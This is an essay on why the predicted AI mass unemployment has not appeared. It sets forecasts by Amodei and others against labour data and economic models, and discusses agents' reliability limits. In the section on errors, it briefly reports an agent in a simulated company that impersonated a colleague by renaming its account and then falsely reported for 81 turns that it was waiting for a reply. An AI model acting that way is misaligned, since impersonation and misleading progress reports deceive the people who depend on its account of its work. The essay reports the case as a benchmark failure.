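# Why the predicted AI mass unemployment has not appeared, and what AI still cannot do

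## What was forecast, and the terms the forecasts use

Technological unemployment is the loss of work to machines. John Maynard Keynes named it in 1930, but the fear is much older. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she worried it would ruin the textile trade and make beggars of her subjects. Since 2025 the fear has centred on artificial intelligence, above all on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, code and analyse documents on request. Several of the people voicing this fear run the companies that build these models.

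The best-known forecast is from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The US unemployment rate was 4.1% in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and 4.0% in November, according to Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026).

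Mass unemployment here means a lasting US unemployment rate of 10% or more. Ten percent is the bottom of Amodei's range and the level that the economic policy framework Anthropic (2026) published in June labels "recession-level disruption". Duration matters because the framework separates a temporary shock, after which the labour market settles again, from an enduring fall in the demand for human labour, and recommends different remedies for each.

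### Tasks, jobs and the ways to lose them

A task is one piece of work with its own output, such as reading a scan. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do and take responsibility for. Radiologists look for abnormalities on scans, but they also check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, talk to other doctors and sign the report. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu base their 2026 book *Messy Jobs* on this distinction. Chicago Booth Review argues that forecasters of job loss often ignore it and conclude that a worker is no longer needed because AI can do one of the worker's tasks.

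Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with. Estimates of it tend to be large. One early study, by researchers at OpenAI, Wharton and the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated that GPT-4, with the software people were likely to build around it, could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46% of workers. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) treats such estimates as an upper bound on automation. Exposure includes tasks that AI only helps with, so an accountant who does every task faster with AI has very high exposure but may take on more clients.

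Displacement is the loss of jobs, or of openings that would otherwise have existed, because AI does the work. Tawil gives a simplified example from an older technology: a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to watch them. Output per worker rises and three jobs disappear. If the three cashiers find other work within weeks, the kiosks have displaced them, but the national unemployment rate has barely moved. A forecast of displacement is therefore a weaker claim than a forecast of mass unemployment, and evidence of displacement does not establish mass unemployment.

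Many of the recent forecasts depend on agents, which are AI models that take many steps by themselves, using software tools, to reach a goal. Where a chatbot would answer a question about a company's accounts, an agent can open the files, run the calculations, look for mistakes and write the report. It can therefore do an employee's work instead of only helping with it. In 2025, Anthropic's own research found that people mostly used AI for help, but Amodei told Axios that use would shift towards automation, perhaps in "a couple of years or less".

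Unemployment can also stay low while employers hire fewer people. The unemployment rate is the number of people who have no job and are looking for one, divided by the labour force, which is everyone who is working or looking. People who give up looking drop out of both numbers. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell in November 2026 even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. Layoffs usually add to the unemployed straight away, but when a firm leaves posts empty, the loss falls on people it would have hired. Many of them are just out of education, and some will stay on at university or take worse-paid work and never be counted as unemployed.

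In Amodei's forecast, as Axios set it out, employers first stop opening new posts, then stop refilling old ones, then replace staff with AI agents. The early stages would therefore produce a shortage of jobs for young workers alongside a low overall unemployment rate, as would an ordinary hiring slowdown.

### The record

Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who won both the Turing Award and a Nobel prize, wrongly predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". His forecast covered what machines could do, but not how they would affect employment.

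Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, made a forecast about radiologists that covered both the technology and the job. At a Toronto conference in 2016, he said that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on examples) would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten, and that people "should stop training radiologists now". Both deadlines have passed. His forecast was more accurate about the technology than about the job, since AI tools are now common in medical imaging but hospitals are short of radiologists.

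Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set the shortest deadline. In January 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and its competitors would have an AI that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer". Amodei's account of Anthropic in January 2026 is a reasonable check on this forecast. By then AI was writing all or nearly all the code for some of the company's engineers, and Amodei thought it might "soon" do an engineer's whole task. By that measure, Zuckerberg was roughly right about when AI would write the code, but too early in expecting it to do the rest of an engineer's work. He gave no date for the effect on jobs, saying only that such a system would eventually reduce the need for people to do this work.

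The other forecasts cover periods that have not ended. Fortune (2025) reported in June that one Anthropic researcher called the automation of white-collar work "very likely" in two years and "almost overdetermined" in five, provided developers have enough of the right kinds of data. A second Anthropic researcher, Trenton Bricken, also expected it within five years. Senator Bernie Sanders's office has warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, expects that "probably none of us will have a job" if AI turns out well, but he gave no date.

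| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines able to do any human work | 1985 | Passed, wrong |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Passed; tools common, radiologists scarce |
| Mark Zuckerberg | January 2025 | AI that works as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Passed; right about much of the coding |
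| Dario Amodei | May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment of 10–20% | Between May 2026 and May 2030 | Running |
| Anthropic researchers | Mid-2025 | White-collar work automated | 2027 "very likely", 2030 at the latest | Running |
| Sanders's office | By April 2026 | Nearly 100 million jobs replaced | Mid-2030s | Running |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | Probably nobody has a job | None | Cannot expire |

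The failed forecasts at the top of this table are weak evidence about those at the bottom, partly because Simon was wrong about machines that were nothing like today's. Hinton's case is more useful because his forecast of ability was roughly right but his conclusion about employment was wrong.

Amodei's forecast has not failed. Its window opened in May 2026 and closes in May 2030, so the low unemployment rate so far is evidence only against the fast end of the range. For even the lower figure to come true, US unemployment has to more than double in under three and a half years. The forecast is hard to test for two reasons. First, it says only that this "could" happen, which no outcome can disprove, so testing it requires reading "could" as "is fairly likely to". Second, the warning tends to be repeated with the same horizon, which moves the deadline. Amodei's January 2026 essay repeats "1–5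 years", and *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) still gave a five-year horizon on 25 November 2026. Counting from that article would extend the window to late 2031, but the fair starting point is the date of the original interview.

### How Amodei's position moved

In May 2025, Amodei described to Axios a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and 20% of people don't have jobs. He presented it as a warning so that governments and companies would prepare. He has returned to the subject several times since, and his emphasis has shifted.

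The next long statement was Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on 26 January 2026. In it he restated the forecast in softer verbs, writing that AI could "displace" half of entry-level white-collar jobs and later describing those jobs as "disrupted". The sentence restating the forecast omits the unemployment figure. He also agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

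The essay compares AI with the mechanization of farming. At first machines made parts of the farmer's work more efficient. Then they took over whole parts of it, and the farmer's remaining work became more valuable because, with machines doing 90% of the job, people could do ten times as much of the other 10%. In the end machines did nearly everything, farm employment collapsed, and people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" employment recovering fully in the same way with AI, mainly because he expects AI to be good at the new jobs too. He calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans".

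The essay also explains the five-year range. Amodei suspected that AI able to do most or all jobs would exist in much less than five years, but he extended the range because some firms would take years to adopt it. The range therefore already allows for slow adoption. If unemployment is still low in May 2030, the forecast as he made it will have failed even if slow adoption is the reason, though slow adoption could support a new forecast with a later date.

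On 5 May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. Speaking in New York beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that the 10% expands to fill people's time and multiplies their output. He invoked the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for the cheaper power. But he added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that the strain might bring "this big disruption".

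Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, took this as a change of story and suggested that Amodei had either learned something new or found the earlier message too damaging while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. But the January essay already contained the 90% arithmetic, as the middle stage of the farming story. In May Amodei described that stage and said little about the last one, so he seems mostly to have changed his emphasis.

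In June, Amodei returned to the last stage in an essay on AI policy. He wrote that there was a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". A footnote refers readers to the January essay for the reasons. His proposals include wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs, and long-term income support if the demand for labour falls permanently. The June passage on job loss is about how long the loss would last. Unlike the 2025 forecast, it gives no number or date, which makes it considerably harder to check.

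In July 2026 Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's own company, Anthropic, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, presented this as contradicting Amodei. Both forecasts could be right, since McCrory's runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030, but nearly all of the rise Amodei predicted would then have to come in the 34 months between. In September Anthropic published scenarios for the US job market under three levels of AI disruption. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, led with the loss of a fifth of white-collar jobs within four years. The table of forecasts omits these scenarios because they describe what would follow from certain assumptions.

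### Three explanations for the gap

There are three competing explanations for why the losses have not appeared. The first is that AI can already do much of the work, or soon will, but unemployment will rise only once employers have reorganised around it. The second is that AI still lacks abilities that whole jobs need, such as working consistently for long stretches, handling cases nobody planned for and getting better at a job by doing it. The third is that jobs survive when some of their tasks are automated, because people do the remaining tasks and demand for the work grows as it gets cheaper.

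Tawil sorts the debate in a similar way, into the alarmed, the patient and the excited, but counts slow adoption among the arguments of the patient. Slow adoption alone only postpones the losses. Amodei accepts it but says it will "merely buy us time". The second view depends on a stronger claim, that today's AI could not do whole jobs even at a firm that had finished reorganising.

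## The case that large job losses are coming and have only been delayed

Low unemployment does not reassure people who expect large job losses, because they think AI is still at a stage where it helps workers more than it replaces them. Tawil calls them the alarmed and traces their conclusion to three premises: within a decade or sooner, AI will be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions; employers will prefer it and lay off large numbers of people; and too few new jobs will appear to absorb them. The conclusion depends on all three. If AI takes the work but enough new jobs appear in time, workers are displaced without mass unemployment.

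### The three premises

The expectation that AI will become more capable extrapolates from a trend. Developers buy more computing power every year, better training methods get more out of it, and access to search engines and other software lets models do more with the abilities they have. In tests built from professionals' real tasks, recent models match or beat experts most of the time. Amodei argues that the remaining weaknesses might not last, because developers and customers find out what each new model does badly, and developers then train the next model on examples of those tasks. Image generators used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people thought this flaw was permanent until developers fixed it. The method should work best on faults that are this easy to spot, and poor judgement that does damage only after weeks in a job would be much harder to turn into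 training examples.

People who expect large job losses think firms will adopt AI mostly because it costs less than workers. AI does many tasks for less than a person would charge, works at any hour, and needs no health insurance or payroll taxes. The incentive is enormous in law, where top professionals often bill more than $1,000 an hour. They still expect people to direct the AI and check its output, and they regard therapists, judges and construction workers as safe for now, but they think firms may hire far fewer juniors. Where established companies are slow to adopt AI, Amodei expects startups to help them or take their customers. Researchers at INSEAD and Harvard Business School found some support for this. They trained a random selection of startups in uses of AI, and those startups earned 1.9 times the revenue of the rest, Tawil reports. But for startups to cause job losses this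 way, they would also have to employ fewer people than the firms they replace, and higher revenue does not show that they do.

History provides more evidence against the premise about new jobs than against the others. Sixty percent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Single trades have collapsed, as hand-weaving did after the mechanised loom spread in the early nineteenth century, and Tawil thinks this is likely wherever demand for a product is more or less fixed. But the collapse of hand-weaving did not reduce overall demand for labour, so people who predict large job losses need to explain why AI would be different.

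### Why AI might differ from earlier machines

The economist Anton Korinek, of the University of Virginia, gives the most general reason to expect large job losses. In his 2025 lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, he divided economic history by what was scarce. Before industrialisation, land was scarce, and populations grew until an extra worker produced about as much as that worker ate. Machines then removed the limit that land had set, and workers became scarce because people multiplied more slowly than machines. Korinek credits that scarcity with raising living standards in advanced economies about twentyfold.

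An AI that could do any worker's job would end the scarcity of labour, because a firm that needed more could start another server farm or build another robot. Competition would push the wage for any job a machine can do towards the cost of the machine. Korinek concludes that no economic law makes new technology create jobs. In his view, it has done so for two centuries because the supply of workers limited production.

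This argument depends on general AI, which Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, define as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. Much of the conclusion follows from this strong definition, which leaves open when such an AI will exist and what it will cost. Korinek also estimates that only 10–20% of the economy is purely cognitive, since most jobs have some physical part. The Richmond Fed lists him as a member of the economic advisory council of Anthropic, one of the companies in this debate.

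Amodei reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI will do everything. He calls AI a general substitute for labour mainly because it also disrupts the jobs that displaced people could move to. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities, so if a machine disrupted only one of these fields, graduates could move to the other two. AI disrupts all three at once, along with any new office jobs. Amodei also argues that AI is advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, so it may shut out people of lower intellectual ability, whom retraining cannot easily help. He stresses how quickly AI is improving, but concedes that speed by itself makes the transition more painful without making the losses permanent.

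### The threshold argument

If all this is right, one possible reason so little has happened is that employment barely responds to AI until AI passes a certain standard, and then responds quickly.

Imagine an agency with 100 translators. At first the AI's drafts save time but are not good enough to send out. Nobody knows in advance which sentences are wrong, so a translator has to check them all. Each translator gets through more documents, the agency cuts its price, and customers order more. Suppose that orders grow exactly as fast as the price falls, and that the AI itself costs almost nothing:

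| AI's share of the work | Output per translator | Price | Orders | Translators needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 50% | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 100 |
| 90% | 10 | 1/10 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 1/100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100% | No translator involved | Cost of the AI | Very many | 0 |

The number of translators needed is 100 × orders × (1 − *a*), where *a* is the AI's share of the work. As long as orders grow in proportion to 1/(1 − *a*), employment stays the same. Once customers accept the AI's output unchecked, *a* reaches 1 and the agency needs no translators. If orders grew faster than the price fell, the agency would hire more translators before it needed none, and if they grew more slowly, it would shed them gradually. Amodei was referring to the same mechanism in May 2026 when he cited Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the slowest part of a system limits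 its speed. Fortune (2026) explained that this makes the human part of a mostly automated job the bottleneck.

Wages could also fall before AI does everything. In a simulation Korinek showed from his paper with Suh, wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then plummet at about 80% automation, when machines are abundant and few tasks still need workers. He offered this as one possibility under particular assumptions. The same paper includes a case in which wages may rise for ever, provided there is always a large enough supply of more complex tasks for people to move on to.

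Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, found signs of such a turn among freelancers. They followed workers on a large online platform from May 2022 to October 2023 and compared how work and earnings changed after the release of ChatGPT with the changes in a comparison group. Translators lost work and earnings, while web developers gained both. In their model of this, each improvement in AI cuts freelancers' costs but also takes some of their market. The savings outweigh the lost market until AI reaches an "inflection point", after which the loss is larger.

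To test the idea, the researchers added eleven more kinds of freelance work and treated the arrival of GPT-4 as a second improvement in AI. Some kinds of work gained both times, some lost both times, and some gained and then lost. None lost and then gained, which fits a threshold that AI crosses in only one direction. The evidence covers two improvements, less than a year apart, on one platform. The researchers chose freelancers because they expected AI to affect them first, so the result may not carry over to employees.

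The argument explains why a calm job market is little guide to what will happen next in a particular occupation, but it works less well for the whole economy. Translators crossed the threshold while web developers were still gaining, so the threshold evidently differs between occupations. If AI keeps improving, some occupations should cross every year, and national figures should show losses that grow gradually rather than a sudden collapse. The longer the calm lasts, the stronger the evidence that few occupations are close to crossing. AI also still seems some way from doing an employee's whole job. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a November 2026 test in which none of six models, including the two strongest, met the research group's standard for an employee.

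### What cheaper AI changes

Once AI is good enough for a task, how quickly employers hand the task over to it depends partly on price. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

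The price of reaching a given score falls fastest, at 75-fold a year, just after AI first reaches it. Two years later, the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. At either overall rate, high prices would be a brief obstacle. At 13-fold a year, a task that AI can first do for $30 would cost about $2.30 a year later and 18 cents a year after that.

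Below the threshold, though, cheaper AI changes much less. Suppose a translator who earns $40 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each AI draft, and each draft costs $1. Each document then costs $11. A 13-fold fall in the price of the AI cuts that to about $10.08, a saving of 8%, and the translator is still needed. Roodman and Bye also warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

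### Why layoffs might wait for a recession

A firm that could already hand work to AI may still have little reason to lay people off this year. Economists call the US job market "low-hire, low-fire". In September 2026 employers made 5.4 million hires, a rate of 3.4%, and laid off 1.6 million people, or 1% of payrolls. In early November new claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week over four weeks, the lowest average on record, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That month, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that this pattern would hold through 2027 and that AI would eliminate more jobs after that. They expect the economy to grow by 2.4% in 2027 and do not forecast a recession.

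The case for delay draws on what firms did in earlier downturns. The Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew. It fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A year earlier, two of his colleagues had cited a common explanation, that firms use recessions to restructure and lay off workers in less productive areas. Briggs also studied 25 occupations disrupted by past technology. For every percentage point that the national unemployment rate rose, employment in them fell by an extra 4% over five years. At that rate, a recession that raised unemployment by four points would reduce their employment by a further 16%.

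This is reasonable evidence that displacement comes in steps, but not that it leads to mass unemployment. Routine jobs never regained their share after those four recessions, yet the unemployment rate is now 4.0%, so most displaced workers evidently found other work or left the labour force.

Goldman's numbers are also much smaller than Amodei's. Briggs estimates that the transition to AI will displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring will lower employment by another 3%. In June he had put the 9% at 15 million workers over a decade. That averages 125,000 a month, while employers laid off 1.6 million people in September alone. If all 15 million lost their jobs at once and none found another, unemployment would reach about 13%. If the losses were spread over ten years and most of these workers found new jobs, the effect on the unemployment rate could be hard to see. The estimate is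 also not very stable. In August 2025 Briggs and a colleague put displacement at 6–7%, within a range of 3% to 14%, using the same assumption that AI would raise productivity by 15%.

### Replies to objections

Some critics expect people to move into physical work. Amodei answers that machines already do much of it and will soon do more, such as driving, and that powerful AI would speed up the development of robots. He is less sure about jobs that need a human touch, but he doubts that they could employ nearly everyone. He also notes that many people already find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist.

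A more technical objection is based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than any assistant still gains by hiring one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on legal work. Similarly, people could keep the tasks where AI's lead over them is smallest. Amodei replies that if AI were thousands of times more productive, even small costs of dealing with people could outweigh the gain, and that wages might be very low even if people kept some work.

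Korinek argues in his lecture that when demand for labour falls, some people lose their jobs at first, but in the longer run the main effect is lower wages, and the number of jobs ends up about the same. The collapse he fears could then happen even with low unemployment, so falling wages would be a better warning sign than the unemployment rate. Goldman puts wage growth at about 3.5%, which it calls subdued.

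### What should be visible, and by when

In *What if labor becomes unnecessary* (2026), a New York Times round table with Korinek and the economists David Autor and Natasha Sarin, one participant suggested that employment effects may be "lagging indicators of a transformation that's already locked in". Without a date, no employment figure could count against that claim. Others who hold this view have been more specific, including Amodei, who told Axios how soon companies might move from using AI as a helper to having it do the job.

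| Holder | What should be visible | By when | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Companies use AI more to do jobs than to help people do them | May 2027, at the fast end | Use that is still mostly help well after 2027 |
| Goldman Sachs | A larger effect of AI on employment | From 2028 | A recession in which exposed jobs fall no faster than others |
| Amodei | Unemployment of 10–20% | May 2030 | A rate still well below 10% |
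| The alarmed, as Tawil describes them | AI able to do the vast majority of white-collar tasks | 2036 or sooner | AI that still cannot finish most whole projects |
| Korinek | Wages that fall as AI takes over most tasks | No date | Wages that keep rising after that point |

The political writer Richard Hanania wrote in November 2026 that it takes real effort to see any movement towards Amodei's unemployment figures. Supporters of the threshold argument can reply that unemployment would not rise much until the threshold is reached. That reply gets weaker with each year without a rise, because if the argument is right, several more occupations should have declined as freelance translation has by 2028 or so.

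The next recession would be the best test of these forecasts. If Briggs is right, the occupations most exposed to AI should lose jobs faster than the rest, and those jobs should not come back in the recovery. High unemployment during the recession would be weak evidence, because the US rate reached 10% in 2009 and went above it in 2020 for reasons other than AI. For Amodei's forecast to be right, the rate would have to stay that high after the economy recovered. If the economy instead keeps growing past May 2030, his deadline will have passed, but Goldman's economists could still say that the recession had not come yet.

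## The case that AI still lacks abilities that whole jobs require

People who think AI's own limits have prevented mass unemployment find support in software, where workers adopted AI early and have had time to adapt. *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, cites a study by Demirer, Yang and Musolff of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Coding agents raised the developers' coding activity by 180%, but product releases rose by only 30% and people did not use apps noticeably more. The essay attributes this gap to AI not being fully reliable. The figures also fit the simpler explanation that writing code was never the slowest part of making a product people want.

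### Peter McCrory's explanation

In his July 2026 essay, McCrory attributed his forecast of little change in unemployment to AI's "stubbornly jagged" abilities, meaning that a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks no harder. His main evidence uses O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks. Lichtenberg reported that McCrory found no occupation in it for which Claude handles every task. A summary in Chinese, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), lists coordinating with people, meeting them face to face and dealing with the physical world among the remaining tasks. McCrory treats these as weak links, an idea from the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones about essential work that is hard to improve. Such work limits a business's output in the way Amdahl's law describes, and people who can do it become more valuable.

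He also argues that skilled users still matter. In seven months of data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the tasks became more valuable, but experts still succeeded more often than other users and recovered faster when Claude made a mistake. People who had used Claude for six months also got better results than newer users, which suggests that Claude can't do the work alone. This finding is weaker, because people who got poor results may have given up before six months.

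The O*NET finding shows what people hand to Claude, which may be less than Claude can do. In a study of the labour market, Anthropic estimated that language models could in theory perform 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while Claude's actual use covered 33%. Inability and slow adoption probably each explain some of that gap. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which McCrory later wrote with two colleagues, is consistent with both explanations. It reports that people at 58 companies said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it.

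The finding explains why no occupation has vanished, but an occupation can keep some of its tasks and still lose most of its workers. McCrory's argument can explain why employment has held up only if demand has also grown, as it did at the translation agency.

### The missing abilities

In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argues that AI agents were not capable enough to do what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted they might. At the start of 2025, Altman said that the first agents might join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". Agents did become good at programming, but Newport found no similar success in other work. In his best-known example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real-estate website.

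That example is out of date. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT 5.5, from a clean start, completed 85% of a test of desktop tasks that take more than 60 steps on average. The two experts Newport quotes also disagree more than he suggests. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, told him that the technology behind these agents would never deliver what the companies had promised. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought only that the work would take a decade instead of a year, which puts him fairly close to those who think the job losses are delayed.

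Between them, McCrory, Newport and the essayist describe five abilities that AI lacks or only partly has. The examples below all come from the job of a clerk who pays a company's suppliers.

| Ability | What the clerk does |
| --- | --- |
| Consistent work over many steps | Pays 500 invoices a month without sending money to the wrong account |
| Handling edge cases | Notices that two invoices under different names are for the same delivery, because one supplier has just bought another |
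| Grounding in the actual situation | Finds out that the goods never arrived, although the system records a delivery |
| Learning from experience | Knows after a few months which suppliers tend to overcharge |
| Judgment on open-ended work | Decides whom to pay late when cash is short |

In an experiment for *GDPval* (2025), a test built from professionals' real tasks, OpenAI's researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5's work got worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A new clerk given the same instructions would struggle too, but would ask a colleague and remember the answer the next month.

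Researchers have only begun to measure whether AI agents learn from experience, meaning whether they remember in this way. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, covers fewer than a dozen papers on whether agents get better from one task to the next, although many developers claim that theirs do. The essayist writes that a clever person can learn a new task in hours or days, while teaching it to a model may take months and millions of dollars.

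Amodei answers that developers train each model on the last one's weaknesses. The essayist replies that most gains since late 2024 came from training that rewards answers a computer can verify, which works well for mathematics and code but much less well elsewhere. No program can verify that the clerk chose the right supplier to pay late, and two managers might disagree about the choice. Businesses also change, so expensive training may be out of date before it recovers its cost. The essayist admits that nobody can make this forecast with confidence, since developers are now building practice environments for office work too.

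### How small errors add up

Much of the argument about consistency rests on a simple calculation. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, one wrong step ruins the task, and errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, the agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Raising accuracy to 99.9% increases that to about 90%.

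An agent that corrects its own mistakes does much better. If it makes an error on a fraction *e* of steps and fixes a fraction *r* of those errors, its chance of completing *n* steps successfully is (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. Fixing 90% of errors cuts a 1% error rate to 0.1%, which raises the chance of success on a 100-step task to about 90%.

| Errors per step | Share of errors fixed | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
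| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 24% | 93% | 47% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | None | 99% | 90% | 37% |

People make mistakes on far more than one step in a thousand and still finish long projects, because they notice most of the mistakes that matter. So the ability to recover may matter more than the error rate, and current agents are not very good at it. The 24% in the table is how often Claude Opus 4.8 recovered when Hu and colleagues put it back into its own failed runs. GPT 5.5 recovered 22% of the time. Both figures are probably too low for the formula, because the experiment left out errors that the agents had fixed in runs that succeeded. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival game, suggests that agents have more trouble noticing mistakes than fixing them. Most agents eventually recovered when the game rejected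 an action, but they lost track of details when they got no sign that anything was wrong.

The assumption that errors are independent can underestimate how often agents finish long tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of requests to software services. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did them one at a time. If its errors were independent, it would finish only 35% of chains of 20 subtasks, but it finished 72.7%. Part of the difference arises because the grading did not re-examine every intermediate step. The rest is probably because a model that completes the early parts of a chain tends to complete the later parts too.

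In another respect the assumption is too optimistic, because a mistake can spoil later steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The formula would count this as one or two wrong steps. It also treats every error as equally serious, although a clerk's typing mistake in a note does no harm and a duplicate payment may be impossible to recover.

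*p*ⁿ is therefore a baseline for comparing real agents, not a description of how they behave. *The Horizon Gap* reaches much the same conclusion and adds that long runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, and that there is no reliable way yet to predict which. For an employer, unpredictable failure may be worse than steady decline, because it is never safe to stop watching the agent.

The same arithmetic applies to a task that a firm repeats. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 41% chance of succeeding all four times. The higher figure matters to a mathematician who needs one correct proof, while the lower one matters to an employer who needs a clerk to get the task right every time.

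### What it costs to check the work

Employers already manage unreliable people by checking their work, and they can do the same with AI. Say a person needs *h* hours to do a task and *c* hours to check the AI's version, and the AI's work is acceptable with probability *q*. If the person redoes every unacceptable piece from scratch, the expected human time is *c* + (1 − *q*)*h*. For a ten-hour task that takes one hour to check:

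- with *q* = 0.16, the person spends 1 + 8.4 = 9.4 hours
- with *q* = 0.5, the person spends 1 + 5 = 6 hours
- with *q* = 0.9, the person spends 1 + 1 = 2 hours

AI saves time only when *q*, the chance that its work is good enough to use, is greater than *c*/*h*, the time it takes to check the work divided by the time it takes a person to do the task. That threshold is 10% in this example. *GDPval* used the same formula but added the few minutes that the model takes to run. Its professionals needed 404 minutes for an average task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, so the break-even point was about 27%. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's 12.5% of the time, so using it would have slowed people down. They preferred GPT-5's work 39% of the time. GPT-5 produced drafts 90 times faster than a person, but with review and repair included, the process was only 1.12 times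 faster.

These figures somewhat understate what the AI can do. They count a draft as a failure whenever a grader preferred the professional's version, and graders most often described GPT-5's losing drafts as acceptable but weaker. Newer models also win much more often. But the gain from better drafts is limited, because the person would still spend *c* hours checking even if every draft were perfect. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that review time alone would cap the gain for GPT-5 in GDPval at 3.6 times.

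The person's hours therefore fall steadily as *q* rises, but not below *c* until the firm stops checking, when they drop to zero. The same sudden drop occurred at the translation agency, which needed 100 translators until customers accepted unchecked drafts. The two camps can agree on this arithmetic but disagree about how soon a sensible firm could stop checking.

Lijo offers a way to calculate when checking an AI's drafts is worthwhile. In his example, a checker needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten more to fix it, while a missed error takes someone ten hours to deal with later. If a draft contains an error, each minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding it, and finding it saves 590 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile as long as more than 5/590 of drafts, or about 0.85%, contain an error. To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below that,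 a firm would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

A company that processes thousands of similar invoices could finish 352 checks quite soon and then stop checking. For work where each piece is different, such as a merger or a building design, a firm may never see 352 comparable cases. A firm that switched to a new model would also have to start counting again. This suggests that checking will end first in routine, high-volume work and may last a long time elsewhere.

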